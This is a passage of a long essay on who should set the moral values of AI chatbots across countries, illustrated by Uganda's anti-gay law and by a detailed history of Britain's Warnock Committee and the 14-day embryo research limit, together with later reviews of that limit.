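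One option is for the chatbot to refuse and explain that the law is the reason. Albergotti gives nearly the same example of how ChatGPT might one day respond in a country with such a law. The user gets no answer, but she knows that one exists and that the state has restricted it. However, if the service records each time it shows this notice, the log becomes a list of people who asked about homosexuality, which could put users at risk in a country where gay sex can lead to life imprisonment. A company that displays these notices should therefore avoid keeping such records, or at least separate them from users' names.

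Silent omission suits the government best. The chatbot might discuss equality in general and leave out sexuality, and the user might think the answer is complete. She is harmed most, but Ugandans who support the law lose something too, because they cannot tell whether the chatbot's answers support their view for good reasons or because somebody removed the opposing arguments. OpenAI's policy rules this out for consumer ChatGPT, but a business that builds its own service on the same model has made no such promise.

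A neutral account would explain the Act, the religious and cultural reasons many Ugandans give for it, and the objections of gay Ugandans and human rights groups. This option gives the user the most help in thinking the issue through. The developer would bear the legal risk, and any staff it has in Kampala might too. A believer who considers the matter settled will dislike seeing it presented as open, and this may also hurt a gay user.

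The last option is to give the answer the model would give anywhere else, which may be a plain yes. The user gets the same treatment as someone in Copenhagen, but parents and clergy who object would reasonably say that a foreign company had taken sides in their country's argument. If the government then blocked the service, Ugandans who only wanted help with accounting or a medical question would also lose it.

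I think the system should give the neutral account by default wherever a fair reading of the law allows it, and otherwise refuse openly, but only where the law clearly forbids an answer. Information that protects life, such as where to get HIV treatment, should stay available either way. For the father in Amman, a setting on his family's phones would be enough.

### Governments, peoples and companies

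The main objection to country versions is that a government's position is not the same as its people's culture. Nearly nine in ten residents of the UAE are foreign nationals, and the citizens cannot vote their rulers out, so a chatbot tuned to the monarchy's politics would represent the monarchy rather than the population. Even a democratic government speaks for a majority at best, and some moral questions have no majority answer, as when Indonesian citizens' answers tied on some survey questions.

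Defenders of country versions reply that companies have no better mandate. Ugandans did not elect OpenAI, whose staff write the Model Spec. OpenAI is uneasy about this role, explaining that if it trained models to decide which instructions to obey according to its own view of what is good for society, it would be "adjudicating morality at a very broad level".

The reply shows that a company's values deserve no automatic priority over a government's, but not that a government should have control. A user who dislikes one company's chatbot can usually switch to another, while a state can impose one position on every service and prosecute people who seek alternatives. But a worldwide developer can spread a mistake to a billion people at once. Which danger is greater depends on whether people can challenge the decision. Estonians can read an ethics centre's criticism of their app, complain to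 a data protection agency and vote against the minister responsible, whereas Emiratis have far fewer ways to object.

A developer could therefore ask for more evidence when a government is less accountable to its people, but it would then have to grade governments, which a company with Emirati investors would struggle to do impartially. Asking every government for the same things would be simpler, starting with a published request that names the law behind it and a body users can appeal to. A repressive law would still be unjust under these conditions, but citizens could see which restrictions came from their government and which from the company.

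There is also less need to divide versions of an AI system by country. Parliament can pass only one embryo law for everyone in Britain, but a chatbot can follow different instructions in a Catholic school and a nearby secular one. Where people want a version that reflects their beliefs, letting communities and families choose serves minorities better than setting one version for the whole country. This doesn't help a sixteen-year-old whose parents choose the version, or anyone whose government forbids the alternatives.

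### A minimum for every version

If country versions may differ, some things should still be prohibited in all of them. OpenAI's prohibitions could serve as this minimum, but the company can rewrite them and they do not bind its competitors.

Human rights law has more authority. Uganda is a party to the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, which protects the freedom to seek and receive information but lets states restrict it when necessary, including to protect public morals. The UN Human Rights Committee, which monitors the Covenant, has said that such restrictions must not rest on the principles of a single tradition. In 2012 it decided that Russia had violated the Covenant by convicting a woman who displayed posters supporting gay people near a school. The European Court of Human Rights gives states wide discretion on embryos, but in *Bayev v Russia* (2017) it ruled against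 Russia's ban on promoting homosexuality to minors and held that a minority's rights cannot depend on the majority's acceptance. A minimum standard built on these decisions would forbid many of the restrictions that governments are most likely to request. It may also not cover the countries that most need it, since the UAE has not joined the Covenant and China has signed but not ratified it.

The Council of Europe's Framework Convention on AI, open for signature since September 2024, is the first binding international treaty on the subject. States outside Europe can join, and the United States was among the first to sign. Parties must keep the use of AI consistent with human rights, protect people's ability to form opinions freely, and provide remedies for violations. Like the Oviedo Convention, it lets any country give more protection than the text requires.

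The treaty would be a weak minimum for chatbots. Its principles apply fully to public authorities and to companies acting for them, so they would cover a ministry's chatbot. For other companies, each state must address the risks but may choose its own measures. States need not apply the treaty to activities that protect national security, which governments commonly give as a reason for restricting political speech. The treaty also relies largely on human rights duties that its members already have, so it does not settle what a chatbot should tell the student in Kampala.

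A shorter list might attract more support because it doesn't require agreement about homosexuality or any other moral question. No version should hide that it has left something out, state as fact something its makers know is false, withhold information that someone needs in an emergency, or report people to the authorities for asking a question. Inspectors could check for hidden omissions by comparing a country version with the worldwide one, but reporting would be harder to detect because it happens out of sight.

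Governments that want the system to omit information secretly would still refuse, since a notice would reveal the censorship to citizens. A developer could then decline to build the version, and its refusal would have more effect if competitors had adopted the same list. But a government can also adapt an open-weight model without any developer's permission, and no contract would bind it.

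## Running a commission that can reach a compromise

A shared minimum standard for AI systems would require people who disagree about right and wrong to accept the same rules. Britain faced a similar problem within its own borders in the 1980s, when it appointed the Warnock Committee, which Verity Harding uses as a model for regulating AI. Mary Warnock, a philosopher and former headmistress, chaired the committee.

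Most of the committee's working papers became available only in 2016. Franklin's *Developmental Landmarks and the Warnock Report* uses them to reconstruct how the members reached agreement. Parts of their procedure would be worth copying, but others gave opponents good reason to complain.

### The remit and the members

In July 1982 the government told the committee to study new developments in human fertilisation and embryology, consider their social, ethical and legal implications, and recommend policies and safeguards. Ministers needed proposals that Parliament might pass and officials could enforce. Warnock (1985), in *Moral Thinking and Government Policy*, recalls that this left no room for idealism, which some members found hard to accept.

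The committee's remit excluded abortion, which kept it out of an argument in which both sides had already hardened their positions. Franklin explains that conservative pressure groups hoped to use the regulation of IVF to overturn the Abortion Act of 1967. But the exclusion left an inconsistency. The committee proposed to ban research on embryos more than 14 days old, while doctors could abort a fetus up to 28 weeks, as The Spectator's *Notes* (1985) pointed out.

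The committee had sixteen members, including Warnock. According to Hansard (1982), the official record of Parliament, the government wanted doctors, lawyers and people with experience of family policy and child care, and promised to include lay and religious viewpoints. The members it chose included Anne McLaren, a leading developmental biologist, and Anthony Dyson, a theologian.

The philosophers Peter Singer and Deane Wells argued that such committees reach vague conclusions, and that governments should appoint people trained in ethics instead. Warnock replied that nobody gives up a belief about life and death because an expert disagrees. She also thought a unanimous committee would have been unrepresentative. She wanted a rule that people would consent to even if some thought it too lax and others too strict.

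### Collecting the evidence

The committee met eighteen times between October 1982 and June 1984. Nearly 300 organisations and individuals working in the field submitted evidence, 21 of them in person, and the public sent another 695 letters and submissions.

In *Ethics, Embryos, and Evidence*, Hammond-Browning (2015) found that of the 97 submissions in which organisations discussed embryo research, 33 supported it, 36 opposed it and 28 took no clear position. The opponents included secular as well as religious organisations. The Royal College of General Practitioners objected partly because an embryo cannot consent to an experiment, and an association of liberal lawyers wanted the law to protect human life from conception onwards.

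Only one submission clearly set out the gradualist view that the committee's recommendations came to resemble, so the committee could not have reached its compromise by counting submissions. In that submission, the Council of Reform and Liberal Rabbis wrote that an embryo's value may rise from zero at conception to "infinity" at birth. The Council argued that research at the very earliest stages could therefore be justified if it aimed to prevent suffering and might eventually save lives.

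The members did not explain how much weight they gave any of the evidence, and they admitted hearing from fewer minority groups than they had wanted. The government never published the submissions, and most of those from organisations have since gone missing from the House of Commons Library. If a commission publishes its evidence and explains how it used that evidence, people on the losing side can at least check whether anyone considered their arguments.

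### The meeting of 9 November 1983

Fifteen of the sixteen members attended the twelfth meeting and spent the whole day on embryo experiments. The first main item was a one-page count of the letters received so far. Eight supported IVF, 123 opposed IVF or surrogacy, and 284 objected to experiments on embryos. The letters were weak evidence of public opinion, because people who are content rarely write to committees. But the members could see from them what resistance they would meet.

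The members chose to ask what moral status an embryo should have, and therefore how much protection, if any, it should get. They did not try to decide when life begins, because they had already agreed that this was a matter of belief as much as science. The civil servants who supported the committee reminded them of their chosen question in a briefing paper.

Warnock gives the philosophical reason for this change. An embryo is alive, but so are an egg and a sperm, so being alive doesn't settle how anyone should treat it. No test can settle whether an embryo is a person in the way that a test can tell a yellow wagtail from a grey one, because to call something a person is already to judge how the law or morality should treat it.

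The philosopher John Harris considered this an evasion, because discussing whether the embryo is a person already means discussing how to treat it. Hammond-Browning concedes that the committee set conditions on research without really arguing for them, but doubts that its members could have agreed on anything if they had first had to define the embryo's moral status. The new question did have a practical advantage, because protection comes in degrees and two people can support the same degree for different reasons.

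The civil servants also divided the decision into eleven smaller questions, including whether scientists could create embryos for research, who should approve experiments and whose consent scientists would need. Another paper described the controls on animal experiments, genetic manipulation and dangerous pathogens, so that members could see how regulators handled other contested research. The members agreed to decide first which types of embryo scientists could use, then up to what age, then for what kinds of research. By the end of the day they had reached a view on every type except embryos created specially for research. In December they set the limit at 14 days, partly for biological reasons and partly because they wanted a limit that people could check on a calendar.

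McLaren's influence is harder to trace because her discussion paper, "Where to Draw the Line?", has never been found. Franklin thinks it was probably the basis for a two-page annex on embryo development. According to the annex, most cells of the early embryo form the placenta and membranes, and only a few form the "embryo proper". This gave members without scientific training a reason to see the earliest embryo as different in kind from a later one. The biology was accurate, but it could not show that the difference mattered morally.

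Jenny Croft, the committee's secretary, had expected sharp disagreement and was surprised by how constructive the day was. All but one of the members present spoke. She had scheduled the factual papers before lunch and the decisions afterwards. This may have helped, because members could ask what an embryo was without appearing to take a side.

### Seven dissents

Seven of the sixteen members dissented from the recommendations on embryo research. Three opposed all research that would destroy embryos, arguing that it was wrong to create something that could become a person and then deliberately destroy it. The other four accepted research on embryos left over from IVF but objected to creating embryos for research. The committee therefore supported some research by 13 to 3, but supported creating embryos for research by only 9 to 7.

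Warnock replied to the three that an egg can also become a person under the right conditions, and that people do not think they have a duty to provide those conditions for every egg. Defenders of the argument respond that research embryos are different because someone deliberately creates them and then destroys them. Warnock thought the scientist's motive, to improve human life, was good. She concluded that the two sides had reached "a point of no reconciliation".

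All sixteen members agreed that the embryo should have some protection in law, and even those who opposed research supported setting up a regulator. A commission can apparently agree on an institution while disagreeing about the practice it will license. Publishing dissents let members stay on the committee without endorsing something they thought wrong. The dissents did little to satisfy LIFE, an anti-abortion organisation, which called them "woefully weak-kneed" and accused the majority of treating its case almost dishonestly.

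### From defeat in 1985 to a law in 1990

The government published the report on 18 July 1984 and, according to Hansard (1984), invited comments until the end of the year. Hammond-Browning found that more responses on embryo research disagreed with the committee than agreed. The Baptist Union and the Presbyterian Church in Ireland, which had been willing to accept research that benefited the embryo concerned, now opposed all embryo research. The Royal College of General Practitioners moved from opposition toward neutrality because its 12,000 members could not agree.

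The first bill in Parliament came from an opponent of research. Enoch Powell, an Ulster Unionist MP, proposed making it a crime to possess or use an embryo created by IVF except to help a named woman have a child. In the debate, recorded in Hansard's *Unborn Children (Protection) Bill* (1985), Powell assumed for the sake of argument that research would produce useful knowledge. He declined to say when a human being begins, a question he considered unanswerable. He argued that the knowledge did not justify using embryos in a way that outraged so many people's instincts. A Labour MP objected that infertile women would need a minister's permission to be treated.

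On 15 February 1985, MPs backed the bill by 238 votes to 66. A writer in The Spectator thought this had "probably destroyed" the report's chance of becoming the basis for a comprehensive law.

But Powell's was a private member's bill, which normally gets little debating time unless the government provides more, and ministers were divided. The Spectator's *Save Life and the Bill* (1985) noted that most of the Cabinet had abstained. On 7 June supporters tried to get the House to sit for as long as the bill needed, but Dennis Skinner, a Labour opponent, had forced a debate on calling a by-election. That debate fills most of Hansard's *Commons Sitting of 7 June 1985* (1985), and MPs did not reach the supporters' motion until 2.15 in the afternoon. Because a minority of MPs had used up the available time, the bill failed and embryo research remained legal.

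The Medical Research Council and the Royal College of Obstetricians and Gynaecologists used the delay to set up a voluntary licensing authority in 1985, so Britain had a working version of the proposed regulator five years before the law required one. According to Hansard, ministers in 1990 knew of no embryo research in the country that had gone ahead without the authority's approval.

Researchers also campaigned through the journal Nature and the group Progress, which aimed to explain embryo research to the public. IVF patients petitioned Parliament against Powell's bill, and Franklin describes Warnock and McLaren as lobbying almost constantly. The campaigners stressed the hope of preventing infertility, miscarriage and inherited disease. The argument sometimes went too far. The week before the decisive vote, nine MPs used a motion, House of Commons' *Human Fertilisation And Embryology Bill*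 (1990), to protest at press reports that a ban on research would stop clinics from screening embryos for genetic disease. Kenneth Clarke, the health secretary, told the House that such testing could continue under a ban, though its developers would argue that they could not have devised it without research.

The government took no side. It drafted two alternative clauses, one permitting embryo research and one prohibiting it, and gave members of both houses a free vote. The House of Lords chose to permit research, and in April 1990 MPs rejected a ban by 364 votes to 193.

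### How much the commission did

The sociologist Michael Mulkay, whose history of the debate Hammond-Browning follows, attributes the reversal to the scientists' united front and to growing division among religious groups. Higher turnout may have been another cause. Only 304 MPs voted in 1985, on a Friday, when many are away from Westminster, compared with 557 in 1990. Support for a ban fell by 45 votes, while support for research rose by 298. Much of that gain probably came from MPs who had not voted in 1985, including those who had entered Parliament since. Some MPs did change their minds, including Douglas Hurd, a Cabinet minister who voted for Powell's bill and then against the ban.

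The campaign seems to have done more than the committee to produce the majority, since MPs backed Powell's bill seven months after the committee reported. But the committee had worked out a compromise that the majority could vote for, with a time limit, a licence for each project and a regulator with lay members. Without it, an MP uneasy about embryo research would have had to choose between banning it and trusting scientists to restrain themselves. The voluntary authority then gave MPs five years of evidence that the rules were workable.

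Because Warnock and McLaren campaigned for their own proposals, the two causes are hard to separate. Their campaigning probably helped the bill pass, but it also gave opponents a reason to doubt that they had been impartial.

### Did the committee favour research from the start?

Some archival evidence supports that suspicion. Croft recorded in October 1983 that Warnock had privately told staff she had no objection to experiments on embryos at any stage, though she recognised that public feeling required limits. Franklin describes the members as largely in favour of research, and thinks the briefing papers led them towards a biological dividing line that would make a limit look less arbitrary.

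But the briefing papers also presented the case for a complete ban. Croft thought it would be wrong for her staff to steer the committee on such a central issue, so she left a proposed limit out of the list of questions. Powell's speech is further evidence that changing the question did not decide the answer. Like the committee, he set aside the question of when a human being begins and asked how society should treat embryos, but he concluded that it should ban the research.

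There is a stronger case for criticising the choice of members. If half the British public had opposed all embryo research, a random group of sixteen people would have included three or fewer opponents only about 1% of the time. This does not prove bias, because nobody knew how the public divided and members may have changed their minds during two years of study. But a government that wants the losing side to accept the result could let organisations on each side nominate some of the members.

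Opponents have complained about later inquiries too. When the House of Lords appointed a committee on cloning and stem cells, David Alton, a long-standing opponent of embryo research, protested that it included nobody who had spoken against destructive research in Parliament. But including dissenters risks splitting the committee. In 2005, only five of the ten members of a House of Commons committee endorsed its report on reproductive technology. According to Progress Educational Trust's *UK committee split over reproductive technology report*, the others complained that it had taken "an extreme libertarian approach from the start".

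The Warnock Committee also met in private, as a commentary from Progress Educational Trust points out. The commentary describes the committee as a largely expert group and calls for a more public debate before anyone changes the 14-day rule. Privacy makes it easier for members to ask basic questions and give up positions they have taken. Publishing the minutes soon after the final report would keep much of that benefit without making the public wait three decades.

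### Two American bodies and a permanent French committee

An earlier federal ethics board had lapsed in 1980. In 1994 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main public funder of American medical research, asked a panel of nineteen people which kinds of embryo research deserved federal money. The panel's proposals resembled Warnock's. They would have allowed federal funding for research on spare embryos, generally up to day 14, and in a few cases for creating embryos for research. One member, the law professor Patricia King, dissented on creating embryos.

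That December, President Clinton ruled out federal money for creating embryos for research. Republicans had just won control of Congress, which in January 1996 banned federal funding for any research that creates or destroys embryos. Congress has renewed the ban every year since.

When President George W. Bush created the President's Council on Bioethics in 2001, he told it to set out competing moral positions fully rather than make consensus its main concern. In their 2002 report on cloning, the members unanimously opposed cloning to produce a child. On cloning embryos for research, ten wanted a four-year moratorium and seven wanted to allow it under regulation. Congress enacted neither policy. The report remains a good guide to the arguments because its members did not have to make them vague to reach agreement. But in 2004 the White House declined to reappoint Elizabeth Blackburn, a biologist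 who had been one of the seven, and critics accused it of choosing members for their views.

France has had a permanent ethics committee since 1983. The president appoints five of its members from the country's main philosophical and religious traditions, and many others come from research and public institutions. In its first opinion, in 1984, the committee called the embryo a "potential human person", attempting a definition that Warnock's committee had avoided. That definition did not settle what laboratories could do. Parliament banned embryo research in 1994, allowed exceptions from 2004 and replaced the ban with a system of authorisation in 2013.

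French legislators also set dates for reviewing their bioethics laws. The 1994 and 2004 laws each called for a review within five years, and the 2011 law called for one within seven. Parliament finished late every time, in 2004, 2011 and 2021. Since 2011 the ethics committee has had to organise public debates before any major reform. In 2018 about 21,000 people attended 271 such events. The law that followed opened fertility treatment to single women and female couples, which the Catholic bishops had opposed. The committee began another round of debates in January 2026 for the next revision, due by 2028.

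With a scheduled review, the losing side knows when it will get another hearing, which may make defeat easier to accept. But French rules on embryo research have mostly become more permissive since 1994, so an opponent of the research could reasonably see the reviews as steps toward looser rules.

### Mandate, membership and a legislature ready to act

| | What the government asked for | Members | What legislators did |
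|---|---|---|---|
| Warnock Committee | Rules for all clinics and laboratories | Professionals and lay people, mostly in favour of research | Passed a comprehensive law after six years |
| NIH panel, 1994 | Advice on federal funding | Mostly scientists, doctors, lawyers and ethicists | Banned the funding |
| President's Council, 2002 | A full account of the competing views | Scholars and scientists, closely divided on research | Passed no law on cloning |
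| French ethics committee | Continuing advice and public debates | Researchers, officials and members from religious and philosophical traditions | Passed laws and revised them repeatedly |

The British committee and the NIH panel made very similar recommendations, so the difference that mattered most was probably their mandate. In return for permitting research, Warnock's committee could offer worried citizens criminal penalties and inspections that would apply to every laboratory, including private ones. The NIH panel had no power over private laboratories. In effect, it could only ask opponents to help pay for research they thought was wrong, which gave them a second objection, that they were being made complicit. An AI company that appointed its own commission would have a similar weakness, because it could promise objectors limits on its own model but not on its competitors'.

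The commissions' membership explains less about their results than their mandates do. Both the Warnock Committee and the NIH panel leaned towards research, but only the Warnock Committee got its way. The Council was more evenly split and stated the disagreement well, but its mandate gave members little reason to resolve it.

A commission also needs a legislature that is willing to decide. The British government controlled the parliamentary timetable and used this in 1990 to get a clear vote on a bill it had prepared. It had the same control in 1985 but left the question open, so that control was not enough by itself. In the United States, opponents of embryo research could win just by attaching a funding ban to an annual spending bill. A comparison of four bodies in three countries is too small to prove which factor was decisive.

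### Can someone compromise over killing and keep their integrity?

Warnock admitted that between limited research and none "there is no halfway". For someone who believes embryos are persons, the 14-day rule saves no lives, because scientists may destroy an embryo on day three and may not keep one alive past day 14. The compromise was between people who saw little wrong with research and people who felt uneasy about it. Committed opponents gained some safeguards, such as the requirement that scientists show they could not do the work without embryos, but they lost on whether to allow the research at all.

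The philosopher Martin Benjamin argued in *Splitting the Difference* (1990) that a person can accept such a settlement without betraying her integrity. Her values may include living peacefully with fellow citizens whose views she thinks are mistaken but reasonable. If the question is morally complex, the facts are uncertain and a decision cannot wait, supporting a middle position may fit her values as a whole better than holding out. She can support the rule as the best one available to people who disagree, even if she doesn't believe it is right.

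Catholic teaching allows something narrower. In 1995 Pope John Paul II wrote that a legislator who cannot overturn a permissive abortion law may vote for one that limits its harm, if his complete opposition to abortion is well known. A politician who follows this teaching may accept a partial gain but does not have to respect the middle position itself.

In a 2005 paper on abortion, Simon Căbulea May argued that moral disagreement gives people only practical reasons to compromise. Someone who believes that a law permits killing may accept a compromise because she lacks the votes for the law she wants. Other people's disagreement might also lead her to re-examine her view. But if she still thinks she is right, she has no principled reason to support a law she considers worse.

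Avishai Margalit argued in *On Compromise and Rotten Compromises* (2010) that people must never agree, even for the sake of peace, to establish or maintain a regime of cruelty and humiliation, one that treats humans as if they were not human. Someone who regards embryos as persons might put licensed embryo research in that category, which would seem absurd to someone who regards them as clusters of cells. So the committee cannot apply this test without returning to the question of moral status that it had set aside.

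Benjamin's argument works best for people who somewhat doubt their own position or see the other side as reasonable. May's is more convincing for people who do neither. A commission cannot expect this second group to endorse its compromise, but it can ask them to obey the resulting law while they try to change it. That request is easier to justify if they had a fair chance to win. The Progress Educational Trust commentary argues that a democracy respects people with opposed moral views by giving them an equal say. By that standard, opponents of embryo research had a much stronger complaint in June 1985, when a procedural manoeuvre blocked a bill that most voting MPs had supported, than in April 1990, when they lost a free vote on a clearly worded choice.

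## Drawing a legal line, enforcing it and revising it

In April 1990, MPs voted to permit embryo research and turned the Warnock Committee's 14-day limit into criminal law. Scientists, inspectors and perhaps a jury would have to be able to tell whether someone had broken it.

### Why 14 days

Cavaliere (2017), in *A 14-day limit for bioethics*, mentions two other limits the committee examined, day 5 and day 11, which she links to the beginning and end of implantation in a pregnancy. Anne McLaren, the developmental biologist on the committee, instead proposed the appearance of the primitive streak. By then, an embryo can no longer split into twins or merge with another. McLaren said that if she had to name the stage at which she "began being me", she would choose this one.

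The 14-day limit also left a margin before the embryo could possibly feel pain. Blackshaw and Rodger note in *Why we should not extend the 14-day rule* (2021) that the central nervous system starts to form at around day 22.

Twinning gives only uncertain support for the 14-day limit. Blackshaw and Rodger cite research suggesting that conjoined twins may, very rarely, arise as late as day 21, which would support a limit a week later. They also cite a 2013 proposal that identical twins separate when the fertilised egg first divides, which would support a much earlier limit. Neither account has definitive evidence. Most embryos never split, so one could also argue that an individual is usually present well before day 14.

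In a 2017 article for the Progress Educational Trust, Warnock gave a more practical reason for setting the limit in days. If the law had named only a stage of development, a scientist accused of keeping an embryo too long could have said it was developing unusually slowly, and each case would have needed an expert investigation. But she wrote that "everyone can count up to 14" and that everyone can keep records. She accepted that the number might have been slightly different.

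Critics on both sides called the limit arbitrary because nobody can identify a moral difference between an embryo of 13 days and one of 15. According to Cavaliere, supporters of research concluded that scientists should be allowed to continue for as long as they could keep embryos alive, while opponents concluded that scientists should never start. Neither conclusion follows from the arbitrariness alone. A voting age of 18 is arbitrary in the same way, but few people conclude from this that infants should vote or that nobody should.

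### How the 1990 Act enforces the limit

The Act sets its limit by both developmental stage and number of days. Under section 3, no licence can authorise anyone to keep or use an embryo after the primitive streak appears. The law treats the streak as having appeared by the end of 14 days, even if it has not. A laboratory must therefore stop when the streak appears or at the end of 14 days, whichever comes first.

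The count starts on the day someone begins creating the embryo and excludes time in storage. If a clinic mixes egg and sperm on 1 March and freezes the embryo at the end of 5 March, a scientist who thaws it three years later has nine days left.

Nobody may create, keep or use an embryo for research without a licence from the HFEA, which the Embryo Project Encyclopedia's *Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act (1990)* describes as the first body of its kind in the world. A research licence lasts up to three years. Applicants must show that their project needs embryos and serves a purpose listed in the Act. There were originally five, including treating infertility and understanding miscarriage. In 2001 Parliament added three more, including research into serious disease, which allowed work on embryonic stem cells.

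The HFEA also inspects laboratories, and Warnock considered it part of that duty to make sure their records are unambiguous. The HFEA's chief executive says in *HFEA Chief Executive, Peter Thompson, on the special status of the embryo* that every embryo "must be accounted for". An inspector can check the number of embryos a laboratory received against the number it still has and its records of when staff destroyed the rest. The weakness of this check is that the laboratory writes those records itself.

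Under the *Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act 1990*, keeping an embryo past the limit carries up to ten years in prison, with or without a licence. Keeping a younger embryo without a licence carries up to two years. A licence holder can escape conviction by proving that they took all reasonable steps to avoid the offence.

In England and Wales, a prosecution needs the consent of the Director of Public Prosecutions, so campaigners cannot prosecute a scientist on their own, as private citizens can for many other crimes. This protects researchers from harassment but leaves objectors dependent on an official to enforce the rule. For most laboratories, losing the licence is probably a more immediate threat than prosecution, because it would end their embryo research without a trial.

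### Did the rule restrain anyone?

When Parliament adopted the limit, scientists could keep an embryo alive for only five or six days, according to the Nuffield Council on Bioethics. Warnock recalled that before 2016 nobody had kept one alive for more than nine days. For a quarter of a century, scientists had to stop before reaching the limit, whether or not they would have respected it. In a blog post about the 2021 paper, Blackshaw suggests that this is why researchers were satisfied with the limit.

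The limit's long survival is therefore poor evidence that it restrained research. The limit did reassure a worried public that scientists would have to stop somewhere. The licensing system around it had an effect from the start, because it applied to embryos of any age.

The 14-day rule faced its first real test in 2016, when teams at the University of Cambridge and Rockefeller University in New York kept embryos alive for 12 or 13 days and then ended their experiments. The American team stopped even though it faced no federal limit, so the rule also had some force as a professional norm. The ten years since are better evidence of the rule's effect than the previous 26, because a few laboratories could probably have gone further but apparently did not. But so few teams can do this work that their restraint shows little about how a large and competitive industry would behave.

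### The case for 28 or 30 days

Researchers soon began asking for more time. They call the period between day 14 and about day 28 a "black box". They can study embryos in a dish before this period and tissue that women donate following a miscarriage or an abortion after it, though the supply of that tissue is limited. The heart and the beginnings of the brain and spinal cord form during those two weeks, so studying this period might help explain miscarriage, heart defects and spina bifida.

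In 2017 the Nuffield Council held a workshop on extending the 14-day limit and found no strong reason to expect rapid progress from a longer one. In 2021 the International Society for Stem Cell Research, whose guidelines many laboratories follow, stopped listing research past day 14 as prohibited. It proposed that reviewers consider such projects case by case where the law and public opinion allow it. The new guidelines could not change British law, but they weakened the professional norm in the United States.

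Sophia McCully, a bioethicist at King's College London, proposed a 28-day limit in a 2021 article, which Cook summarises in *Another call to abolish the 14-day rule for human embryo research*. She argued that scientists cannot understand changes in the first two weeks without seeing what they lead to. She also thought it inconsistent to allow much later abortions, and research on the resulting tissue, while forbidding experiments on an embryo that nobody meant to implant. Someone who supports legal abortion because of the pregnant woman's interests could reply that this reason doesn't apply to an embryo in a dish, since no woman is carrying it.

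Blackshaw and Rodger answered that scientists had barely begun to use the second week, and that an embryo in a dish may develop differently from one in a womb. The second point is serious, because if the dish distorts development, experiments in the extra days could produce misleading results.

In November 2024 the HFEA nevertheless concluded that the government should extend the limit, and saw good arguments for 28 days. Thompson reports that the regulator did not think scientists had to exhaust research on the first two weeks first, since research on later development would answer different questions. Under the HFEA's proposal, researchers would have to justify each project past day 14 to a licence committee and keep embryos only as long as needed to answer their question. Each licence would state its own number of days, so an inspector could still check compliance by counting.

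The Nuffield Council went slightly further in December 2026 and recommended 30 days. The original reasons for the 14-day limit do not support this number, because by day 30 the embryo is normally a single individual and its nervous system has started to form. Concern about pain still allows an extension, since even by the unusually early estimate that Blackshaw and Rodger cite, pain is not possible before 12 weeks. The legal limit remains 14 days until Parliament acts.

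### How the Nuffield Council consulted the public

The Council's review began in early 2025 and had four phases. According to its *Reviewing the 14-day rule project aims and objectives*, the Council first studied the science, then the ethics, and then held a public dialogue. In the last phase, a multidisciplinary working group used all this evidence to compare the policy options. The review was due to finish in summer 2026 but ran a few months late.

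The dialogue started with discussions among 135 people, including members of groups that medical research often overlooks and people with relevant personal experience. Their discussions helped the organisers prepare material for the main event, which the Council describes in *Citizens’ Summit to explore public views on future of the ‘14-day rule’* (2026). The polling company Ipsos recruited a sample meant to reflect the UK population, and about 110 people took part. They spent 25 hours over six sessions learning about embryo research, deliberating and reaching conclusions. A design company wrote fictional scenes set in future homes and workplaces to show what different rules might mean for ordinary people.

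This answered several complaints about the Warnock Committee, whose members the government chose and whose evidence it never published. In a 2017 YouGov poll, 48% of respondents supported extending the limit to 28 days, 19% wanted to keep the existing limit, 10% wanted to ban embryo research altogether and 23% did not know. A group of 110 with the same views would include about 11 people who wanted a ban, so their view would at least be represented.

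Even a perfectly random sample of 110 people has a margin of error of about nine percentage points, so the summit is weak evidence of how the whole country would vote. It is better evidence of which arguments people find persuasive after they have had time to consider them. The summit was also about the future of the time limit, so participants who thought all embryo research was wrong were being asked how long research on an embryo should be allowed to continue.

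Experts disagreed about the result in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to report from an independent ethics body*. Norah Fogarty of King's College London thought 110 people was a normal size for such an exercise, and argued that 30 days would let scientists study the stages at which congenital conditions arise. Robin Lovell-Badge, a biologist at the Francis Crick Institute, welcomed the proposal, provided review and oversight were robust.

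Anna Smajdor, an ethicist at the University of Oslo, objected that members of the public had heard about the benefits from scientists, who stand to gain most from the change. She recalled earlier promises that embryonic stem cells would cure all kinds of diseases, which now seem exaggerated. If participants overestimated the benefits, careful deliberation would not have corrected this. At a future summit, independent reviewers could reduce this problem by reporting how often past promises about embryo research came true.

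The Council's independence is also open to question. In the Progress Educational Trust's *NCOB director calls for modernisation of embryo and fertility research regulations*, the Council's director, Danielle Hamm, warned that Britain could fall behind in fertility research if its rules did not keep pace with science. She did not endorse a particular number of days, but she apparently said this before the review had finished, and an opponent of extending the limit could reasonably have wondered how open the outcome was.

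### Embryo models and the limits of a definition

A limit on embryos also requires a definition of an embryo. The 1990 Act originally covered live human embryos "where fertilisation is complete". Scientists then learned to clone animals by putting the nucleus of an adult cell into an egg, without fertilisation. In November 2001 an anti-abortion group persuaded the High Court that cloned human embryos fell outside the Act. Parliament quickly banned placing a cloned embryo in a woman. Higher courts later ruled that the Act had covered cloned embryos from the start, because its purpose was to regulate human embryos however they were created.

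Parliament rewrote the definition in 2008. Under the current text of the *Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act 1990*, an embryo is "a live human embryo", including an egg undergoing fertilisation or any other process capable of producing an embryo. This wording avoids tying the law to one technique, but it is circular. In 2005, a House of Commons committee had recommended that Parliament stop trying to define the embryo, according to Times Higher Education's *UK Parliament Science and Technology Committee Report on Human Reproductive Technologies*. It wanted the law to specify which kinds of embryo a clinic could implant, and to regulate the others only as research material.

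Stem-cell-based embryo models now test the newer definition. Scientists make them without eggs or sperm, by prompting pluripotent stem cells to organise themselves into structures that copy parts of early development. In 2023 Jacob Hanna's team at the Weizmann Institute in Israel produced models that resembled a 14-day embryo after about eight days in the laboratory. Even if the 14-day rule applied to such a model, the number of days it had been growing would be a poor guide to its development.

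British law does not explicitly regulate these models. Researchers have agreed a voluntary code, which forbids transferring a model to a womb. The Act lets clinics place only certain kinds of embryo in a woman, but it is unclear whether that restriction covers a model if it is not legally an embryo. Ministers can make regulations to extend the definition of an embryo to new entities. In 2024 the Nuffield Council recommended relying on voluntary governance at first and moving to legislation later.

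It is difficult to decide which embryo models to include. Thompson explains that Warnock thought embryos deserved protection because they have the potential to become people. Someone who agrees might be untroubled by a model that looks like an embryo but cannot develop into a baby. Someone concerned about pain would ask whether the model has nerve tissue, and others might be disturbed by its human form alone. In *What are the morally relevant features of stem-cell-based embryo models?*, Starr (2026) discusses an ethical framework that the biologist Naomi Moris and colleagues have proposed for this research.

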